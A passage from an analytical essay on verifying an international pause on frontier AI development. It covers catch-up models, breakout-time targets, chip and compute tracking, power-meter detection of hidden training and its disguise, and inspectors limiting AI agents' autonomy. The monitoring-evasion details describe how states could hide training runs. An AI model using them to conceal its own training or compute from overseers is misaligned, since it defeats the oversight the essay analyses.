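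The time available for a response includes the time needed to decide on one. An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks. Judging can be slow. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

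Parties to an AI agreement could spend all the time they have to respond on a similar argument. Daley wants them to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

### A window that shrinks as compute grows

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how long such a window might be. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause developing more capable AI, but they continue safety research and their chip stocks keep growing. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader paused if it secretly resumed work.

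The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. The follower then depends on its own slower research, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months in the model.

In the simplest version, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and the time to catch up is

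T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13 percent and u at 3.9, T comes to 12 months. In the full model, research speeds up as chips accumulate and models improve, and Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent so that the result is again 12 months.

In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles once a year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries hasn't changed. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two. Suppose inspectors have a one-year deadline for detecting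 cheating, which is adequate at the start of the pause. If the follower began cheating a year into the pause and inspectors noticed ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have passed the leader.

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to stay in the agreement. Each gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying, so any higher chance deters cheating.

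Deterring cheating takes a 32 percent chance of discovery, and a shorter window requires more monitoring to reach it. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 points buys a 32 percent chance of discovery only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

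A 32 percent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the odds as in the model, but a reckless one still has a 68 percent chance of going undetected. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent takes six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that much monitoring would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

### How far to trust the dates

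Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time follow judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values the paper gives to survival and strategic control. The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation supportable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, that date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is below the critical window on the first day.

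The model also depends on the follower believing that the leader would restart. Gan tests this with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower would face no penalty if discovered, and no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

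The most important assumption here is that a temporary lead is decisive. Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen level. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the follower passes that level and the leader is still the first to build AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. Passing the leader therefore matters only if a country can use a short lead, for example to launch an attack that its rival can't yet block. If it can't, late discovery of the cheating does little damage in this calibration, even if it comes after the follower has passed the leader.

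The window for a response shrinks because compute grows, and an agreement could limit that growth. Two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including MIRI's, would cap chip production. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. If a pause on training leaves chip factories running at full speed, the warning time gradually shrinks.

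### A target breakout time for AI

Gan's countries pause at whatever level they have reached. They could instead choose a stopping point from which cheating would take a long time, as negotiators did when they aimed to keep Iran a year away from the material for a bomb. A September 2026 proposal would apply this idea to AI by setting the permitted level of capability so low that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to a gravely dangerous system. Examples of such systems include AI that improves itself without human help and AI that helps someone carry out a biological attack.

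The main reason to set the limit well below the danger line is that AI speeds up its own development. Good models help researchers build better ones, so the last fifth of the distance to a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it. A limit just below the line could leave almost no warning, even if every permitted model were harmless. By contrast, having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up the enrichment of the other half.

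The second reason is that estimates of breakout time are uncertain. A breakout time that negotiators estimate at three years might really be one year, which still gives slow institutions a chance to react. If they aimed for one year and were wrong by the same factor, they would have four months.

Negotiators could reach the target by limiting models, chips or both. The proposal suggests that permitting GPT-6 with some number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting only a weaker model with twice as many chips. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level and order the deletion of models above it.

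The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace. Its target is two to three years, so today's best models are already too close. It therefore favours destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which would also deprive competitors of the strong models they use for distillation.

Deleting those weights would gain between four and eight months, but the target requires about a year more than exists now. Published models can't be recalled, so deletion can't push the starting point back further than the best open-weight models. The proposal puts those models six to eight months behind the closed frontier, and Epoch AI's general index puts them four months behind. A company that kept its chips, data and staff could also train a replacement. Most of the extra time would have to come from limits on chips.

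AI breakout time would also be hard to measure. Experts could calculate Iran's from kilograms of uranium and numbers of centrifuges, but there is no comparable way to calculate how long a team would take to get from one model to another that nobody has built. Specialists already disagree by years about when AI will automate its own research, and governments would bring those disagreements into every negotiation over the limit. Like the Iranian estimate, an AI estimate would leave out hidden sites.

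The politics look at least as hard. The weights marked for deletion belong to American companies, which would lose products they sell, while Chinese developers would mostly lose the chance to learn from them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts nuclear arms control as a template for red lines, thresholds and crisis channels in AI, but not for enforcement. It asks whether Washington would accept a freeze that it couldn't confirm Beijing was honouring. A breakout target doesn't answer that question, but it offers a better way to choose limits because it makes negotiators consider how much warning each one provides.

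### What plays the part of uranium

Calculating a breakout time requires something to track. Nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium, which is scarce, countable and necessary for a bomb. An AI agreement could track chips, the compute a run has used, or the weights, and the choice determines when the breakout time begins.

| Object treated like uranium | The clock starts when | What others can still do | Main weakness |
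|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips go missing or leave monitored sites | Search for them, seize them, halt production of more | Chips also have lawful uses, and one chip can serve any number of runs |
| Compute used | A run passes a set number of operations | Stop the run before it finishes | The amount needed for a dangerous model keeps falling |
| Weights | A model exists that is worth copying | Limit where it runs and on how many chips | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can prove deletion |

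The claim that late detection is worthless makes most sense if model weights are like the uranium in a nuclear weapons program, because the countdown to a usable dangerous capability then starts only when training ends. But weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

Chips have the physical properties that make uranium controllable and, like centrifuges, can be reused. Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole system on chips. They think an agreement must cover every site with enough capacity to break it. They consider shutting down a monitored site reliable even when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, because an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They say governments could also halt production of new chips, since only a few firms make the essential parts.

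The IAEA defines a significant quantity of uranium, and a similar threshold can be set for chips. If an H100 does useful training work at 30 percent of its top speed, inspectors who want a year's warning of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, have to notice when about 100 chips disappear. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 10,000 chips. Satellites can find most sites of that size if nobody is hiding them. A year's warning from tracking chips therefore looks feasible for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but very doubtful for one of 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger thefts leave less time, and 100,000 missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine hours.

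Measuring the compute used gives a later warning than counting chips, but it measures the violation itself. Daley defends it as a warning sign for the near future, but not as a permanent one. Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. An agreement would do best to count chips for early warning and act on the compute used, treating model weights as what escapes if both fail.

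### Three alarms for one secret run

Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days. At 30 percent of the chips' top speed, the run uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 26 times MIRI's limit, and passes that limit on day 4. The state then needs 18 days to 30 weeks to make the model usable, so the model is ready between day 118 and day 310. Other governments might find out on day 50, 100 or 190.

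An alarm on day 50 is most likely if the chips are at a declared site, where a power meter should usually detect hidden training within a day. In the small experiments in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the best disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. On the same chips, the 100-day run would take between 193 and 367 days, so disguising it would leave more time to respond. However, the method relies on a regular rhythm in the power supply, so other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. Nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre.

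A hidden site has no meter, so an alarm during the training run has to come from people. Scher and Thiergart think that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could be in use within a year. An alarm on day 100 might come from an audit that finds unexplained chip-hours. By day 190 the evidence may be the effects of the model itself, which Baker and colleagues warn might not be visible until its use causes harm or gives an unfair advantage.

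| Response | Day 50, halfway through | Day 100, run complete | Day 190, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Possible, but a half-trained checkpoint may survive | Too late | Too late |
| Seize or switch off the chips | Prevents the second half and most post-training | Prevents most post-training and large-scale use | Ends large-scale use, and also post-training if the violator is slow |
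| Repair defences | At least 68 days before the model is usable | At least 18 days before | Up to 72 days after |
| Restart their own programme | 50 days behind the violator | 100 days behind | 190 days behind |
| Prevent a stronger successor | Yes | Yes | Probably, with as little as 18 days to spare |

The table assumes that other governments can reach the chips, which is often the hardest part. Inspectors at a declared site could have the power cut within hours if the host state allowed it. Few governments would risk a war by raiding a hidden site in a country with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes options short of a raid, such as export controls, sabotage of important chip suppliers, and cyberattacks that poison the training data or damage the processors. Export controls work slowly, and once the run has ended,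 all of these options do little except hold back the next one. Sabotage could also provoke the escalation that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

A successful seizure on day 50 would greatly delay the planned run, which would still need 500,000 chip-days. If the violator had 1,000 chips hidden elsewhere, finishing the run would take 500 days. It could instead post-train the half-finished checkpoint, which at DeepSeek's scale would take those 1,000 chips about a week. The resulting model would be weaker but might still be dangerous if the violator had aimed far beyond the danger line.

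On day 100 the violator already has a fully pretrained model. The 1,000 hidden chips would be enough for modest post-training, but a larger round of reinforcement learning would take them about 14 weeks. They could also run only a tenth as many copies of the finished model as the seized cluster could have, or between 1,500 and 10,000 at once if the model were about as demanding to run as Mistral Large 4.

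By day 190, a fast violator has been using its model for ten weeks, while a slow one is still 17 weeks from having a usable model. Responding to the slow violator then is almost as valuable as it was on day 100. Governments wouldn't know which violator they were facing, so they would have to prepare for the fast one.

If the researchers never had to wait for chips, the earliest successor would appear on day 208, about three months after the first usable model. With realistic waits, it would appear between about day 330 and day 420. Seizing the cluster on day 190 would therefore very probably be early enough to prevent it. This may be the most valuable response that late detection allows, and it fails only if nobody can reach the chips.

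### Misuse by a few people

A small group, such as a unit of the violating state or criminals who obtained a copy, can use a finished model on a single server, so seizing the large cluster hardly affects them. After day 100, other governments can't stop the group from having the model, but they may still be able to prepare before the group does harm.

Once a model is usable, defenders mostly can't respond in time to prevent a break-in at one poorly defended organisation, because the attack comes at most a few days later. An alarm on day 50 leaves organisations at least 68 days to install overdue security updates, but one on day 190 may come ten weeks after the first attack. The claim that late detection is nearly worthless is therefore close to correct for the first victims.

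It is less accurate for attacks across a whole country, which probably take weeks to months to prepare. If the fast violator started its campaign on day 118, an alarm on day 100 leaves 18 days plus the preparation time. By day 190, the campaign may be over or may have barely begun. Defenders could use the warning to look for intruders already inside their networks and to search for weaknesses with the best models they are allowed to run. Fixing those weaknesses is the slow step, so in a few weeks defenders would protect the most important systems but leave many others exposed.

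A biological weapon takes much longer, probably at least several months, even for a state with scientists and laboratories. By day 190 such a project could be at most 72 days into the work that depends on the model. Governments would still have time to watch purchases of equipment and materials, prepare vaccines and treatments, and put pressure on the people involved.

Once a few people hold a copy of the weights, the danger lasts indefinitely, because weights don't decay. Detection then helps only by prompting people to prepare, and how much difference that makes depends on the agreement. If other countries are still developing AI, detection mostly brings forward work that public models would soon have made necessary anyway, but under a ban it may be the only reason anybody prepares.

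### A strategic lead

A state that wants a lasting advantage needs to run many copies of its model, do experiments and build a succession of better models. All of this takes chips and time, so late detection leaves more opportunity to respond.

Gan's model gives a rough measure of the time left for one response, in which the other country restarts its own programme. The table subtracts the date of each alarm from the catch-up times in the model. It assumes that the secret work starts on the first day of the run. This favours the defenders, because each month of secret experiments before the run would shorten the response time by a month.

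| Alarm | Time since the run began | Time left at the start of a pause | Time left after one year | Time left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | 1.6 months | 10.4 months | 7.0 months | 4.1 months |
| Day 100 | 3.3 months | 8.7 months | 5.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Day 190 | 6.2 months | 5.8 months | 2.4 months | None, two weeks too late |

On these figures, an alarm at the end of the run (day 100) is in time in every column if the other country can restart within two and a half months. An alarm three months later (day 190) is still in time during the first year, but it is too late two years into the pause, when the catch-up time has shrunk to 5.74 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time at the start of the pause is only 4.4 months. The day-100 alarm then leaves about five weeks to respond, and the day-190 alarm leaves no time.

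So the strategic version of the claim is wrong for a clear leader early in a pause, but becomes right as rivals catch up or accumulate chips. Daley's milder bargain is easier for the defenders because they have no programme to restart, and a violator has to overtake rivals who are still advancing.

If the violation happened at a declared company, the other parties could also use inspectors there to restrict the model. AI Frontiers proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading companies, with access to internal messages, code and records of computer use. Such inspectors could limit how much compute goes to internal inference, cap the time that AI agents work alone, and stop the agents from starting training runs. A finished model could then do little AI research. This depends on the host state keeping the inspectors in place after they catch it cheating,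 and Iran's case gives little reason to assume that it would.

AI Frontiers also argues that secrets leak so readily that a country racing ahead would soon bring its rival to the same level. Theft could shorten a lead, but a secret project would have tighter security than a commercial laboratory. Every stolen copy also gives one more party a model that can't be recalled.

Restarting a month faster helps as much as detecting a month sooner, because the test adds the two delays together. In Gan's example, each extra month of restart time ends the agreement about four months sooner. A country that has dispersed its researchers and switched off its machines might take far longer to restart than the one or two months Gan considers. It could shorten the delay by keeping a team together, a cluster ready and its training code tested. This readiness would also let the country cheat faster, so its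 rivals would want inspectors there too.
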